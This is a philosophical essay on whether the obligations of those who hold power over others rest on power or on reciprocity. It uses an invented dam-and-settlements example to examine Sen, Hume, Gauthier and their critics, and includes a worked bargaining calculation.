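# Whether the obligations of those who hold power over others rest on power or on reciprocity

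## The question and the distinctions it needs

Parents hold great power over the lives of their infants, governments over the people they rule, and firms over the people who live beside their plants. A few companies now hold some measure of this power through the AI systems they control. Hardly anyone denies that those who hold such power have obligations to the people under it, but philosophers disagree about where the obligations come from. On the power view, people who can make or ruin another's life owe that person something because of that power alone, even if they get nothing in return. On the reciprocity view, obligations grow out of mutual benefit or fair exchange. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen compared the two views in *The Idea of Justice*, where he wrote of effective power and "the obligations that can follow unidirectionally from it". *Why Justice?* (Rasmussen and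 Den Uyl, 2013) quotes the passage in order to criticise him.

When the powerful and the dependent exchange benefits, the two views mostly agree about what the powerful should do. They disagree when the dependent have nothing to give, because such people may have a claim on the powerful under the power view but not under the reciprocity view.

Some philosophers use "obligation" only for what a person takes on voluntarily and "duty" for the rest. Jeske (2019), in *Notes to Special Obligations*, thinks this restriction is too narrow and that the choice of word makes no difference, so both words can mean what someone morally ought to do.

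### A dam and three settlements

In this invented example, a company runs a dam and sells electricity to a town. A village downstream has its own generators and buys nothing, but it would flood if the company opened the gates at the wrong time. A hamlet in the next valley has never had any dealings with the company. Its rains have failed for two years, and an old canal connects the reservoir to its wells. If the company opened one sluice for a week, the hamlet would get through the season and the company would lose a little electricity. The dam did nothing to cause the drought, since the river never fed the hamlet, and the water in the reservoir belongs to the company.

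The company trades with the town, can harm the village, and can help the hamlet. It has power over all three. The town is a poor case for testing the two views against each other, because either view can explain whatever the company owes its customers.

### Four questions in one complaint

Suppose a villager complains that the company should sound a siren before it opens the gates. The complaint raises four questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

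The ground of an obligation is the fact that makes it exist. Here it might be the company's power over the village, a promise the company made when it built the dam, or simply that villagers can drown. The ground is separate from what the obligation requires, which might be a siren or a telephone call, with an hour's notice or ten minutes. It is also separate from enforcement, meaning who, if anyone, may compel or punish the company, such as a court, a regulator or the villagers. Motive is a person's reason for doing what the obligation requires, and it is separate too. The gatekeeper may sound the siren because he fears prison or because his sister lives by the bridge.

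Confusing these leads to bad arguments. "No court would order the company to send water to the hamlet, so it owes the hamlet none" is invalid because it moves from enforcement to ground; friends owe each other a good deal that no court would enforce. "Nobody can say how many litres, so there is no duty" makes the same mistake by moving from content to ground. Confusing motive with ground causes the most trouble in this debate. People often keep bargains because they expect something back. That expected return may also be what makes the bargain binding, but this needs a separate argument. The opposite camp can make the same mistake about pity for the helpless, which moves people to act but does not settle whether helplessness creates a duty.

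We also need to separate the grounds of a duty from conditions that merely put someone in a position to act on it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, a woman at a bar learns that someone has slipped poison into her neighbour's drink. She must warn him. Her seat and her knowledge make the warning possible, but on the entry's account the reason she has the duty is that her neighbour is a rational or sentient being. Anyone else in her seat with her knowledge would have the same duty. Now suppose she has promised to remind a friend, whenever he starts to drink, that he has given up alcohol for Lent. A stranger in her seat would not have that duty, and her promise is part of the reason she does. Philosophers call the warning a natural duty, which everybody owes to everybody, and the reminder a special obligation, which arises from a particular relationship or past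 act.

The company's contract with the town is clearly like the promise, but its control of the sluice is harder to classify. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that distance does not matter in itself, since someone far away who could save a drowning man by pressing a button would have the same duty as someone on the bank. A sceptic will say that the sluice is such a button, and that the company's power over the hamlet only puts it in a position to help, like the person on the barstool. Jeske holds that any account of special relationships has to exclude "mere causal proximity". A defender of the power view who treats power as a ground in its own right has to show that it is more than such proximity.

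### Power and return

Effective power is the ability to make a large difference to someone else's life, whether or not law or contract confers it. The company has effective power over the hamlet because it decides whether the wells there fill, though no document gives it this authority. Those subject to such power are vulnerable, which means that their important interests are exposed to another's acts or omissions.

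Two related terms describe more specific arrangements. Domination is subjection to someone who can interfere at will, even if they use that power kindly. If the gatekeeper could open the gates whenever he pleased and answered to no one, the villagers would live under domination even if he had never been careless. A fiduciary holds discretionary power over another's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. The company in the example is not the hamlet's fiduciary, but it would become one if, say, it agreed to manage a drought reserve on the hamlet's behalf.

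An obligation is unidirectional when one party owes it to another regardless of any return. If the company releases the water and the hamlet sends back a cartload of apples, the obligation was still unidirectional, provided it would have held without the apples. We can test for this by removing the return and seeing which obligations remain. When the town stops paying its bills, the company may stop supplying it, because that duty depended on the money. But it does not follow that the company may cut off the town's hospital without warning at midnight in January. Anyone who thinks it may not do so accepts that the company has an obligation that does not depend on payment.

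Mutual advantage is a reciprocity view on which rules bind because each party does better under them than without them. The company and the town both gain from a rule that people honour contracts. The rules cover the village only if it has something to offer or withhold. Perhaps the company reaches its turbines by the village's only road, which the villagers could block. Both sides would then be better off under a rule against floods and blockades. The hamlet has nothing to offer or withhold, so the rules don't cover it.

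Fair return also concerns benefit, but it appeals to fairness rather than self-interest. It holds that those who receive benefits or join in cooperation owe a proportionate return. Suppose every household along the river spends two days each spring clearing fallen timber from the channel, which also keeps the dam's outlet clear. The households will continue whether or not the company helps. Self-interest therefore gives the company no reason to join in, so mutual advantage, at least in this case taken alone, gives it no duty to. Fair return may well give it one, since the company has been benefiting from other people's work. Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, objects that accounts built on a natural duty to provide others with essential benefits ignore this requirement of "appropriate return for benefits received".

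Commercial reciprocity is narrower than either, since it is a duty owed in exchange for payment, custom, labour, data or something else of market value. It covers the town's bills and the wages of a villager who works in the turbine hall. It does not cover the river-clearing, which is still reciprocity although nobody buys or sells it. So a company that has proved it never did business with someone has not yet proved that it owes that person no return. The distinction makes no difference for the hamlet, which has not paid anything, cleared the river or made any threats.

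### Perfect and imperfect duties

A perfect duty has fixed content, and a definite person can claim its performance. An imperfect duty leaves some choice about when and how to act, and often about whom to benefit. The supply contract gives the company a perfect duty to the town. The duty not to flood the village is also perfect, and each villager can insist on it. A duty to relieve drought looks imperfect, because a firm with that duty could choose which hamlet to help, when to help, and whether to give water or money.

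Scholars usually trace the distinction to Kant, who defined a perfect duty in a footnote to the *Groundwork* as one that "allows no exception in the interest of inclination". A person cannot get out of such a duty merely because he would rather do something else. Scholars still disagree about whether this implies that imperfect duties do allow such exceptions. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* reads the footnote as strong evidence that they do, while Pauline Kleingeld thinks Kant was declining to commit himself. *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties* (2023) divides the latitude that imperfect duties leave into latitude about which ends to pursue and latitude about when and how far to pursue them.

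Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals* divides duties less neatly, and *Imperfect Duties* (2013), in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, favours a spectrum, from duties that come with a right to compel performance to those with the widest latitude. A spectrum suits the hamlet's case better than two categories would. If there is one hamlet within reach, one canal, and a week before the wells give out, the company has very little left to choose. If the company has a loose duty to relieve drought, that duty may have narrowed to a duty to open this sluice by Friday. Whether the hamlet then gains a right to the water is a separate question.

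None of this matches the contrast between power and reciprocity. The duty to return a favour is often imperfect, because the company could repay the river-clearers with men or machinery, this spring or next. And a duty that depends on no return, such as the duty not to drown people, can be as strict as any other.

### Not harming and helping

The village case does little to support the power view, because the duty not to harm may rest on neither power nor reciprocity. The village pays the company nothing and is at its mercy, yet scarcely anyone thinks the company may flood it. But a hiker on the slope above must not kick a boulder down onto the village either, and he has no dam, no licence and no standing control over anyone. A defender of the power view can answer that the hiker, for a moment, has effective power too. In that sense, though, everybody has power over anybody within arm's reach,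 and the appeal to power explains nothing that "do not harm people" leaves unexplained. The case is still a problem for a strict believer in mutual advantage, who has to explain why the company may not flood villagers who cannot retaliate.

Much therefore depends on whether not harming and helping are different duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* surveys the arguments. Philippa Foot tied the difference to rights. People have negative rights against interference and positive rights to aid, and it generally takes more to justify overriding the negative ones. Warren Quinn defended this priority by arguing that if others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, he would have no real say over his own body, which would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that giving priority to rights over the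 upper half of the body would also settle conflicts between people, so Quinn's defence doesn't show what makes negative rights specially worth respecting.

James Rachels challenged the distinction with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith and concluded that killing in itself is no worse than letting die. Quinn replied that this confuses how blameworthy an act is with how hard it is to justify. A police search of someone's house is easier to justify than an ordinary citizen's entry, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, letting die might be easier to justify than killing, even though unjustified cases of either are equally vile. Quinn's reply seems right, but it only defends the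 distinction against Rachels's argument and does not prove it. If Rachels is right, leaving the hamlet dry is as bad as flooding the village when the losses are equal. This would strengthen the hamlet's claim but give little support to the power view, because the claim could rest on a duty everyone has to prevent harm.

A dam makes it hard to separate doing harm from allowing it, because the dam is itself a barrier. If the company empties its reservoir onto the village in a dry month, it sends down water that the river would never have brought, which is doing harm on almost any account. Suppose instead that the dam is holding back a storm flood that would otherwise have swept through the village, and the company opens the gates to spare its turbines. Some philosophers count removing a barrier as doing harm, some count it as allowing harm, some decide case by case, and some give it a category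 of its own. Jeff McMahan's test is that removal merely allows harm if the agent provided the barrier and the barrier either needs more from the agent or has not yet begun to work. The company provided the dam, which is already working, so the answer depends on whether a standing dam needs more from its owner. Concrete stays up by itself, which suggests that opening the gates does harm. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a difficulty about a hangman who owns his trapdoor. Keeping the trapdoor shut takes the continued use of his property, so perhaps it does need more from him, and the same could be true of the company's dam.

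The storm is therefore the only version of the village case that seriously tests the two views. If opening the gates only lets the river do what it would have done without them, then keeping them shut is a kind of help, and the rule against harm no longer applies.

The case is different if the company neglects the wall while a crack spreads through it. This is more than a failure to help, because the company built the wall. Compare someone who put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who drinks from it every afternoon. Intuitively, she must warn him even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning, although she should save five people rather than one if she had endangered none of them. Her earlier act changes what she owes now. Similarly, the company has a duty to mend the crack largely because it put the villagers in danger. People can accept this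 duty whether they think the obligations of the powerful rest on power or on reciprocity.

Who owns the water matters for a similar reason. If the dam had cut off a stream that once filled the hamlet's wells, the hamlet could say that the company was withholding the hamlet's own water, and its complaint would be much closer to the village's. Timothy Hall argues that the moral status of denying people a resource depends largely on who has a right to it. This is why the example gives the hamlet no claim to the reservoir and the dam no part in the drought. The company has sold the hamlet nothing, taken nothing from it and put it in no danger, so if the company must still open the sluice, neither exchange nor the rule against harm can be the reason. The reason might be the company's power over the wells, or a duty of aid that everyone has but only the sluice's owner can carry out.

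## Sen's argument that effective power creates obligations

The dam company has no bargain with the hamlet, but Sen's argument in chapter 9 of *The Idea of Justice* (2009) implies that it owes the hamlet at least serious thought. Sen rejects the idea that the only sound basis for treating other people reasonably is what each party gains from cooperation. He finds this idea throughout the social contract tradition, from Thomas Hobbes to John Rawls, though scholars dispute whether Rawls's theory rests on advantage. Sen grants that mutual benefit explains a great deal, and that people can secure it through enforceable contracts or through customs that they keep voluntarily.

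### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises:

1. Someone is free to perform a certain action.
2. She judges that the action would make the world more just.
3. Anyone who is free to perform an action, and judges that it would make the world more just, has an obligation to consider seriously whether to perform it.

It follows that she has an obligation to consider the action. Suppose the manager of the dam can open the sluice whenever he likes, and judges that a week of water for people with dry wells would be more just than a little extra electricity. By the third premise, he must consider opening it. None of the premises depends on anything the hamlet has given the company or might give it later, so the obligation is unidirectional.

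Sen's conclusion is weaker than his opening words suggest. He first writes that a person with the power to reduce injustice has a strong argument for "doing just that", and he repeats the phrase in chapter 13. But he points out that one person may face more actions that meet both conditions than she can carry out. He therefore does not demand that she perform them all, and speaks only of "acknowledging the obligation to consider the case for action".

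These statements are consistent if we separate a reason from a duty. The manager's power gives him a reason to open the sluice, which other reasons may outweigh, and his duty is to take that reason seriously. Chapter 17 supports this reading. Sen writes there that the step from a reason to help someone to an actual duty to help is not simple and that no single formula covers it.

A manager who puts the hamlet on the agenda but gives it only thirty seconds has not considered it seriously. In chapter 17 Sen lists what a person should take into account: how important the other person's freedom is, how far anyone can influence it, her own circumstances, and how effective she is likely to be. She may not brush the matter aside as "none of one's business", so she needs a reason to refuse. If the manager finds that the water would get the hamlet through the season with almost no sacrifice, and finds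 no reason against releasing it, it is hard to see how he could think the matter through honestly and still keep the sluice shut. If the reservoir were nearly empty and the town's hospital needed the turbines, he could think it through in the same way and refuse. The obligation to consider therefore comes close to an obligation to act when help is badly needed and requires little sacrifice, but falls well short of one when the sacrifice is large.

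Read literally, the second premise lets the powerful escape their obligations by staying ignorant. A manager who never asks about the hamlet's wells never judges that opening the sluice would be more just, so he has no obligation to open it. Sen's earlier wording, in which a person "can see" that a change will reduce injustice, suggests extending the premise to cover whatever she would notice if she took reasonable care to look.

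The same premise also depends on a standard of justice that it does not supply. Someone who thinks justice consists entirely in keeping fair bargains could accept every premise and still conclude that the manager has nothing to consider, since the company has broken no bargain with the hamlet and sending water would not make the world more just. The argument therefore cannot refute the reciprocity view on its own. Sen judges justice by the lives and freedoms people actually have, and by that standard the dry wells are already relevant.

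Even with this standard, Sen does not expect impartial people to agree about every case. In his example, three children quarrel over a flute. One appeals to the happiness it would bring, another to economic equality, and the third to the right to enjoy the product of one's own labour. Sen thinks that all three claims can survive careful scrutiny, and that fair judges might decide differently. The company could likewise point out that it built the reservoir, while the hamlet points to its wells. This may be why Sen limits his claim. If good reasons can conflict, having power may oblige someone to weigh them without settling what she should decide.

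### Animals and a mother's child

Much of the persuasive force of Sen's argument comes from two illustrations, because most people already accept an obligation in both cases and no bargain obviously explains it. He attributes both to the Buddha in the *Sutta-Nipata*, an early collection of Buddhist discourses. In one, as Sen reads it, human beings have some responsibility towards other animals precisely because humans are enormously more powerful.

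The other illustration is a mother and her child. She can make a huge difference to the child's life by doing things the child cannot do for itself. She does not have to expect anything back, or imagine a contract between them, to understand that she has an obligation.

Sen adds that his argument does not rely on the mother having given birth to the child, although he allows elsewhere that this may also matter. If she owed the child care because she had brought it into the world, her obligation would come from something she had done, like an obligation to keep a promise, and the example would not show that power creates obligations. The argument applies equally to an adoptive mother or a grandfather looking after the child for the winter.

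Sen also gives some weight to family ties. In chapter 10 he discusses Arjuna, the warrior in the Sanskrit epic *Mahabharata* who is reluctant to kill his own relatives in battle. Sen treats Arjuna's concern for them as the kind that leads people to acknowledge special responsibilities to their own children, or to children they have brought up. A real mother may therefore have more than one ground for the same obligation.

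Even if we set birth aside, a mother's obligation might come from something other than her power. She has usually taken on the child's care, and other people leave the feeding to her because they assume she is doing it. A walker who finds a baby alone in a mountain hut is a clearer case. He did not put the baby there and has agreed to nothing, yet hardly anyone thinks he may leave it there. This supports Sen's claim that the obligation does not depend on getting anything in return. It gives less support to the claim that power creates the obligation, because the walker, like the woman who learns of the poisoned drink, may only have a duty that anyone in his place would have.

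Both illustrations involve a large difference in power, but none of the three premises requires one. Suppose two neighbours are equally strong and equally rich, and each sees a way to correct an injustice to the other. The premises give each of them a reason to consider doing so. The imbalance in the illustrations removes the prospect of a return, so the mother's help cannot be explained as a way to get something back. It also makes her help matter more, since the child cannot manage without it.

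Sen concedes that an ingenious contract theorist could work out a case for the mother's obligation too, but he objects that this would be a roundabout way to reach a conclusion that follows directly from her power. This objection is rather weak, because a long derivation can still be the right one. A stronger objection would be that an imaginary contract protects the child only if whoever designs it has already decided that the child counts.

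### The mother in the *Sutta-Nipata*

In his notes, Sen cites two English translations of the *Sutta-Nipata* but doesn't specify a verse. The best-known match for his illustration is the discourse on goodwill, the eighth in the first part of the collection. In the version from BuddhaDust's *Khuddaka Nikaya*, one should "cultivate an unbounded mind towards all beings", just as a mother protects her only son with her life.

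The verse uses the mother differently from Sen's argument, as a comparison that shows how strong and protective goodwill should be. It does not mention that her child is helpless or that she can do things the child cannot. The discourse also extends the same goodwill to every living thing, including, in the translation at Access to Insight, beings "weak or strong, without exception". If the obligation came from our superior power, we would expect the weak to have a special place in it, but they have none here.

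The verse also stresses that the boy is the mother's own and only son, a tie that Sen leaves out. The discourse recommends goodwill as a state of mind, as part of a discipline for someone who seeks peace. In the translation at Dhamma.gift, the person who keeps to this discipline and has the right conduct and insight is never born again. That gives the practitioner a reason to cultivate goodwill that doesn't depend on being stronger than others.

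If this is the passage Sen had in mind, the argument from unequal power is his own reconstruction, though the text supports parts of it. Goodwill in the discourse requires nothing from the beings who receive it, just as the obligation in Sen's argument does not depend on any return. A mother caring for her small son is also clearly a case of the strong caring for the weak, although the verse does not emphasize this. The verse is more demanding than Sen in one respect, because the mother would give up her life for her son, while Sen asks only for serious consideration.

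Sen's later essay, *The Contemporary Relevance of Buddha* (2014), praises the Buddha's "reasoned approach to ethics, politics, and social relations" and, in a note, refers readers to chapters 8 and 9 of the earlier book for a fuller discussion. The case for obligations of power therefore depends on the argument in chapter 9. Doubting that the Buddha made that argument is not in itself a reason to doubt its premises.

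### Human rights and imperfect duties

Power also matters in Sen's wider theory of justice. He judges how well off people are largely by their capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do and be what they have reason to value. In chapter 13 he points out that a capability is a kind of power and so can give its holder obligations, whereas happiness cannot. The manager owes the hamlet no more when his mood improves, but if an engineer repairs a jammed sluice for him, he may need to consider using it to help the hamlet.

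Chapter 17 applies this to human rights. For Sen, declaring a human right means making an ethical claim that a certain freedom is so important that other people should consider what they can reasonably do to secure it. The claim can be sound even if no law recognises it. Sen uses an invented woman called Rehana to show that some freedoms don't qualify. Her freedom from assault plausibly qualifies as a human right, and so does basic medical care when she is seriously ill. Her freedom from telephone calls at odd hours by neighbours she detests is not important enough. Tranquillity may be extremely important to her, but it probably doesn't qualify either, because other people can do so little to provide it.

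Power therefore affects human rights in two ways. Whether a freedom qualifies as a right depends partly on whether people in general can influence it, and what a particular person must consider doing depends partly on what she can do. It follows, though Sen does not draw this out, that Rehana's claim to tranquillity would become much stronger if somebody discovered a reliable way to give it to others, even though it would matter to her no more than before.

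These rights carry both perfect and imperfect duties. A would-be torturer has a perfect duty not to torture. Everyone else has an imperfect duty to consider how torture might be prevented and what they can reasonably do about it.

Sen's main illustration is the murder of Catherine Genovese in Queens, New York, in 1964. In his account, people watched from their apartments while a man repeatedly attacked her. One of them shouted at him to leave her alone, but nobody called the police until long afterwards. Later researchers have questioned how many people saw the attack, but the example works if even one person understood what was happening and had a telephone. Sen says three terrible things happened: Genovese lost her freedom from assault, her killer broke a perfect duty, and the onlookers broke an imperfect duty to give reasonable help.

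Sen's verdict on the onlookers is harsher than anything in chapter 9. A witness who thought carefully about calling the police and then went to bed would have met an obligation to consider the case, but she would not have given reasonable help. Sen explains in a note that his verdict assumes it would have been reasonable to do something, such as calling the police without delay. Given that assumption, he treats the duty as one to act, not only to think. The argument in chapter 9 does not establish this stronger duty without a further premise, perhaps that a person who has considered the matter and found an easy and effective way to prevent something terrible must then use it.

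Onora O'Neill has objected to universal rights to goods such as food and medical care. She argues that the content of such a right is obscure unless we can connect each person who has it with somebody who has the matching duty, and that only institutions can make this connection. Sen answers that a right can go with imperfect duties before any institution exists, and that one of those duties may be to press for one to be created.

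This seems right about whether duties exist, since people can have reason to build a clinic before anyone has the job of running it. It is less help to a sick woman who wants to know which of several million people has wronged her by not building it. O'Neill's difficulty is much smaller where only one party has the power to help, as in the hamlet, where people know who controls the sluice.

Maurice Cranston raised the related objection that poor countries could not provide social security and paid holidays for everyone. Sen replies that no state can prevent every murder either, yet nobody concludes that there is no right to life. A right we cannot yet fully secure still gives us reason to secure more of it. The reply works as long as someone can do something to help secure the right. Otherwise, the right would fail Sen's own test, as Rehana's right to tranquillity does.

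### An employer, a worker and the law

The philosophers Douglas Rasmussen and Douglas Den Uyl, who criticize Sen, worry more about what happens when obligations of power become law than about private morality. In *Why justice?* they call responsibilities based on effective power "defined", because a rule or an end determines what counts as success before anyone acts. They call responsibilities under mutual benefit "open", because the parties agree on their content.

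Their example is a well-off employer, W, who offers a job to a poor man, P. Suppose the goal is for P's family to have enough to eat. Under effective power, the success of the hiring depends only on whether the family has enough to eat. Under mutual benefit, it depends only on whether W and P agreed to this job on these terms, so the hiring can succeed even if the wage will not feed the family and neither of them thought about that.

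A job that both men want at a good wage succeeds as an agreement and meets the end. A job that P accepts at a starvation wage succeeds as an agreement but fails to meet the end. If an official orders W to hire P at a good wage over W's objection, the hiring meets the end without an agreement. *Why justice?* takes this further, arguing that by the standard of effective power, a hiring could succeed if only W agreed, if only P agreed, or if neither did. Compulsory transfers of wealth also meet the end without an agreement, since the poor man has the money whether or not the rich man consented.

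Rasmussen and Den Uyl (2012), in *Justicia e imparcialidad en Amartya Sen*, a Spanish version of the same paper, conclude that effective power makes agreement practically irrelevant. They therefore want to severely limit its use at what they call the structural level, the basic rules that a state defines and enforces for everyone. They do not want mutual benefit to supply those rules either, though they think it comes closer. In their view, the basic rules should protect each person's ability to direct his own actions, and the state should not use them to increase welfare or justice in the world. This also challenges Sen's second premise, because people who disagree about what social arrangements are for will disagree about which actions make the world more just.

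The objection is least convincing about P. Sen's aim is people's freedom, which for him includes how things come about. P's consent would be irrelevant if the aim were only to feed his family. Sen imagines a young woman, Sula, who has decided to go out dancing. If the people in charge order her to go out that evening, they violate her freedom even though she does what she had already chosen to do. By the same reasoning, an official who forces P into a job he would gladly have taken has wronged him, so P's agreement matters to any duty to enlarge his freedom.

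W's case is harder for Sen. An official who forces W to hire P, or taxes him to feed P's family, restricts W's freedom for the sake of someone else's. Sen can reply that W's freedom counts too and that we have to weigh it against P's hunger. Rasmussen and Den Uyl do not want the state to do this weighing, because a large enough benefit to P could then always justify coercing W. Nothing in Chapter 9 would persuade them otherwise.

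The argument does not need to, however, because its conclusion is not about coercion. Sen concludes that W must seriously consider helping P, and no official can check whether W has done so. France has a law that punishes some failures to help people in danger, but it does not punish failing to consider helping, and Sen notes that its application has been quite unclear.

Rasmussen and Den Uyl also say that intentions do not seem to matter in Sen's notion of effective power, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to deliberate. If W hires P purely for profit and never considers how he lives, P's family eats, but W has not done what Sen asks. If W instead thinks carefully about P, realises that he is too ill to work, and pays for a doctor, W has met his obligation through an act that nobody had defined in advance.

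Sen does not want to turn every moral claim into law either. He thinks a wife has a right to an effective voice in family decisions, but that it would be a mistake to put her husband in custody for failing to consult her. He thinks public criticism is a better remedy. But he does think legislation is sometimes the right way to secure a human right, and that people can have human rights to subsistence and medical care. Rasmussen and Den Uyl's objection therefore applies to the laws he would support on these matters. Someone could accept it completely, oppose every such law, and still believe that W would be wrong to pass P's door each morning without a thought.

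Their objection to the link between power and human rights is stronger. They argue that people have human rights because they are human, so these rights would exist even among perfect equals with no government. A relation of power can then at most be the occasion on which someone must honour a right, not the source of that right. This is surely correct about torture. A prisoner's right not to be tortured does not come from his jailer's power over him, although that power puts him in danger.

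Sen can accept much of this, because he bases rights on the importance of freedoms. He appeals to power mainly to explain why people who did not cause a violation may still have to act on it. How much they must do varies with what they can do. If the people of the hamlet have a right to water, they have it because they will go thirsty without it. The company's control of the sluice explains why its manager must think about their wells, while a baker in the town, who could do nothing for them, need not.

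## Obligations that rest on mutual advantage or fair return

Sen's argument does not require the weaker party to be able to give anything back. A theory that bases obligation on benefit has to start from what each party can offer, so it must address what, if anything, is owed to people who can offer nothing, a question David Hume answered in 1751.

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume traces the rules of property and promising to their usefulness. He imagines changes to the human condition and asks whether the rules would still be useful. If nature gave everyone more than they wanted, nobody would bother to call a field his own. If people cared about strangers as much as about themselves, they would not need promises. At the other extreme, the survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever will keep them alive, and a good man who falls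 among ruffians may take anyone's sword to defend himself. Justice is useful only between these extremes, where goods are scarce but work can increase them, and where people favour themselves but can see what they would gain from restraint. Philosophers now call these conditions the circumstances of justice.

Hume's next example adds that we owe justice only to those with some power to resist us. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks we would be "bound, by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage" to them, but would owe them no justice. They could own nothing against our will and would have to hand over whatever we wanted at once. He thinks our dealings with them would not count as society, which "supposes a degree of equality", because we would only command and they would only obey.

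The laws of humanity therefore limit how we may treat the creatures but do not guarantee them anything. A humane master could take a creature's field, provided he did not beat it off the land. Still, the duty of gentle treatment is one-sided, since the creatures can do nothing to earn or enforce it. Hume does not derive this duty from our strength. Compassion is the only check on our conduct he mentions, so it is unclear whether the duty comes from our power over the creatures or simply from their capacity to suffer.

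Hume's denial that the creatures are owed justice is open to question even on his own terms. He says rules of property would be useless in such a world, because "no inconvenience ever results" from a power so secure, but they would be very useful to the creatures. His claim is true only if usefulness means usefulness to the stronger side, or to a society that already leaves the creatures out. In the same section he says justice serves the public. Someone who takes the public to include everyone affected by the rules could accept his general theory and still reject his conclusion about the creatures.

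People can also be wrong about whether they hold this kind of power. Hume writes that the superiority of Europeans over Indians "tempted us to imagine" that the same terms applied to them, and that Europeans abandoned humanity as well as justice. He adds that men in many nations reduced women to near-slavery, but that women could usually use their charms to break up the men's alliance. The explanation is patronising, but it contains a useful point. A group is strong only while its members act together, so people who could never resist the whole group may still have something to offer some of its members.

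### Gauthier's attempt to derive morality from rational choice

Hume kept a duty of humanity alongside justice, but the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive moral rules from rational choice alone. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), he describes justice as the rational disposition to cooperate. He assumes bargainers who take no interest in one another's welfare, because he wants rules that people would have reason to accept even without affection or a prior wish to be moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* distinguishes this approach from contractualism, the tradition of Kant and Rawls, in which respect for persons requires principles that we could justify to each of them.

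Gauthier first has to explain why anyone would keep an agreement when they could gain by cheating. Suppose the dam company promises to warn the village before opening the gates, and the village promises to keep the road to the turbines clear. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side might do best by taking the benefit and skipping its own part, yet both do worse if both cheat than if both keep their word. A person who always does whatever benefits her most at the moment will cheat, but a constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating. Gauthier argues that this disposition benefits her overall, because others will make agreements with her that they would never risk with a cheat.

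The argument works only if people are fairly good at recognising each other's dispositions and need partners. If a company can do everything it wants without the village, it loses nothing when the village decides not to trust it.

Gauthier also limits what people may bring to the bargain. If robbers could keep what they had stolen and bargain from there, they would gain from the robbery. His proviso, adapted from John Locke, forbids people to better their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. In *Right constraints*, Lehning (1990) explains that Gauthier measures worsening against what the other person could expect if the first party were absent, and that failing to improve someone's situation does not count as worsening it.

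The dam example shows how much depends on this baseline. The hamlet's wells would be dry even if the company had never existed, so keeping the sluice shut does not worsen the hamlet's situation, and the proviso allows it. The proviso forbids the company to empty its reservoir onto the village in a dry month, because that would leave the villagers worse off than they would have been without the company. But in the storm, the river would have flooded the village even without the company and its dam. The proviso therefore seems to let the company open the gates to spare its turbines, even if it would lose very little by keeping the gates shut.

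Lehning objects that Gauthier relies on rights that nobody agreed to. People start bargaining already owning their abilities and the goods they have rightfully acquired, and these holdings affect everything they agree to. Gauthier also gives every bargainer an equally rational representative, so that nobody gains by haggling better. Lehning finds it odd to remove differences in bargaining skill while letting other differences in natural ability affect the result.

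Lehning makes a similar point about land. Gauthier lets a person take land out of common use if everyone else ends up at least as well off as before, but he concedes that people should take only equal shares of goods in fixed supply. Lehning replies that land is generally in fixed supply, so Gauthier's own reasoning should have led him to equal initial shares.

### Dividing twenty units

Suppose a strong party can produce 10 units of value alone and a weak party can produce 2. Together they can produce 20 and divide it however they like. Since they could make 12 by working separately, cooperation adds a surplus of 8. Hardin (2009) points out in *Bargaining for Justice* that Gauthier's theory applies only to this surplus.

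Each party begins by claiming as much as it can without leaving the other worse off than it would be alone. The strong party claims 18 and the weak party claims 10. These claims add up to 28, so the parties must make concessions. Gauthier compares the concessions as fractions, which avoids having to compare how much a unit is worth to each party. *Morals by Agreement (Part 2)* (2010), a blog commentary on his fifth chapter, sets out a formula that we can put in words as follows:

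relative concession = (claim − final share) ÷ (claim − what the party can get alone)

The fraction is 0 for a party that gets its whole claim and 1 for a party that gets no more than it could get alone. Suppose the strong party proposes to take 16 and leave 4. It would concede 2 of the 8 units it could gain, or one quarter, while the weak party would concede 6 of its possible 8, or three quarters. Minimax relative concession is the rule that makes the largest such fraction as small as possible. In this case it makes the fractions equal:

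(18 − 14) ÷ 8 = (10 − 6) ÷ 8 = 1/2

The strong party gets 14 and the weak party gets 6. Each gains 4 units because the two can transfer value one for one. In other bargains, equal fractions might mean very different gains.

The proviso can change these numbers. Suppose the strong party would have made 7 alone and the weak party 5, but the strong party took 3 units from the weak one before they bargained. The proviso undoes the theft, so they start from 7 and 5. The surplus is still 8, and they end with 11 and 9.

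Now suppose nothing was stolen, but the strong party gets better at working alone. The weak party can still make 2 alone, and together they can still make 20.

| Strong party alone | Surplus from cooperation | Strong party's share | Weak party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 14 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 16 | 2 | 17 | 3 |
| 18 | 0 | 18 | 2 |

When the strong party can make 18 alone, the surplus is zero, and the weak party gets only the 2 units it could make anyway. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, because neither side has anything to concede. The weak party works as well and needs as much as before, but its share has fallen from 6 to 2 because the strong party has a better alternative.

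Dividing the surplus differently would not help. If the parties split it in proportion to what each can make alone, the weak party would get 3⅓ in the first case and still only 2 in the last. In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the problem as a bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his newer principle, which takes the fraction of its possible gain that each party receives and makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. This again gives 14 and 6 in the first case and no gain in the last, where there is no surplus for any principle to divide.

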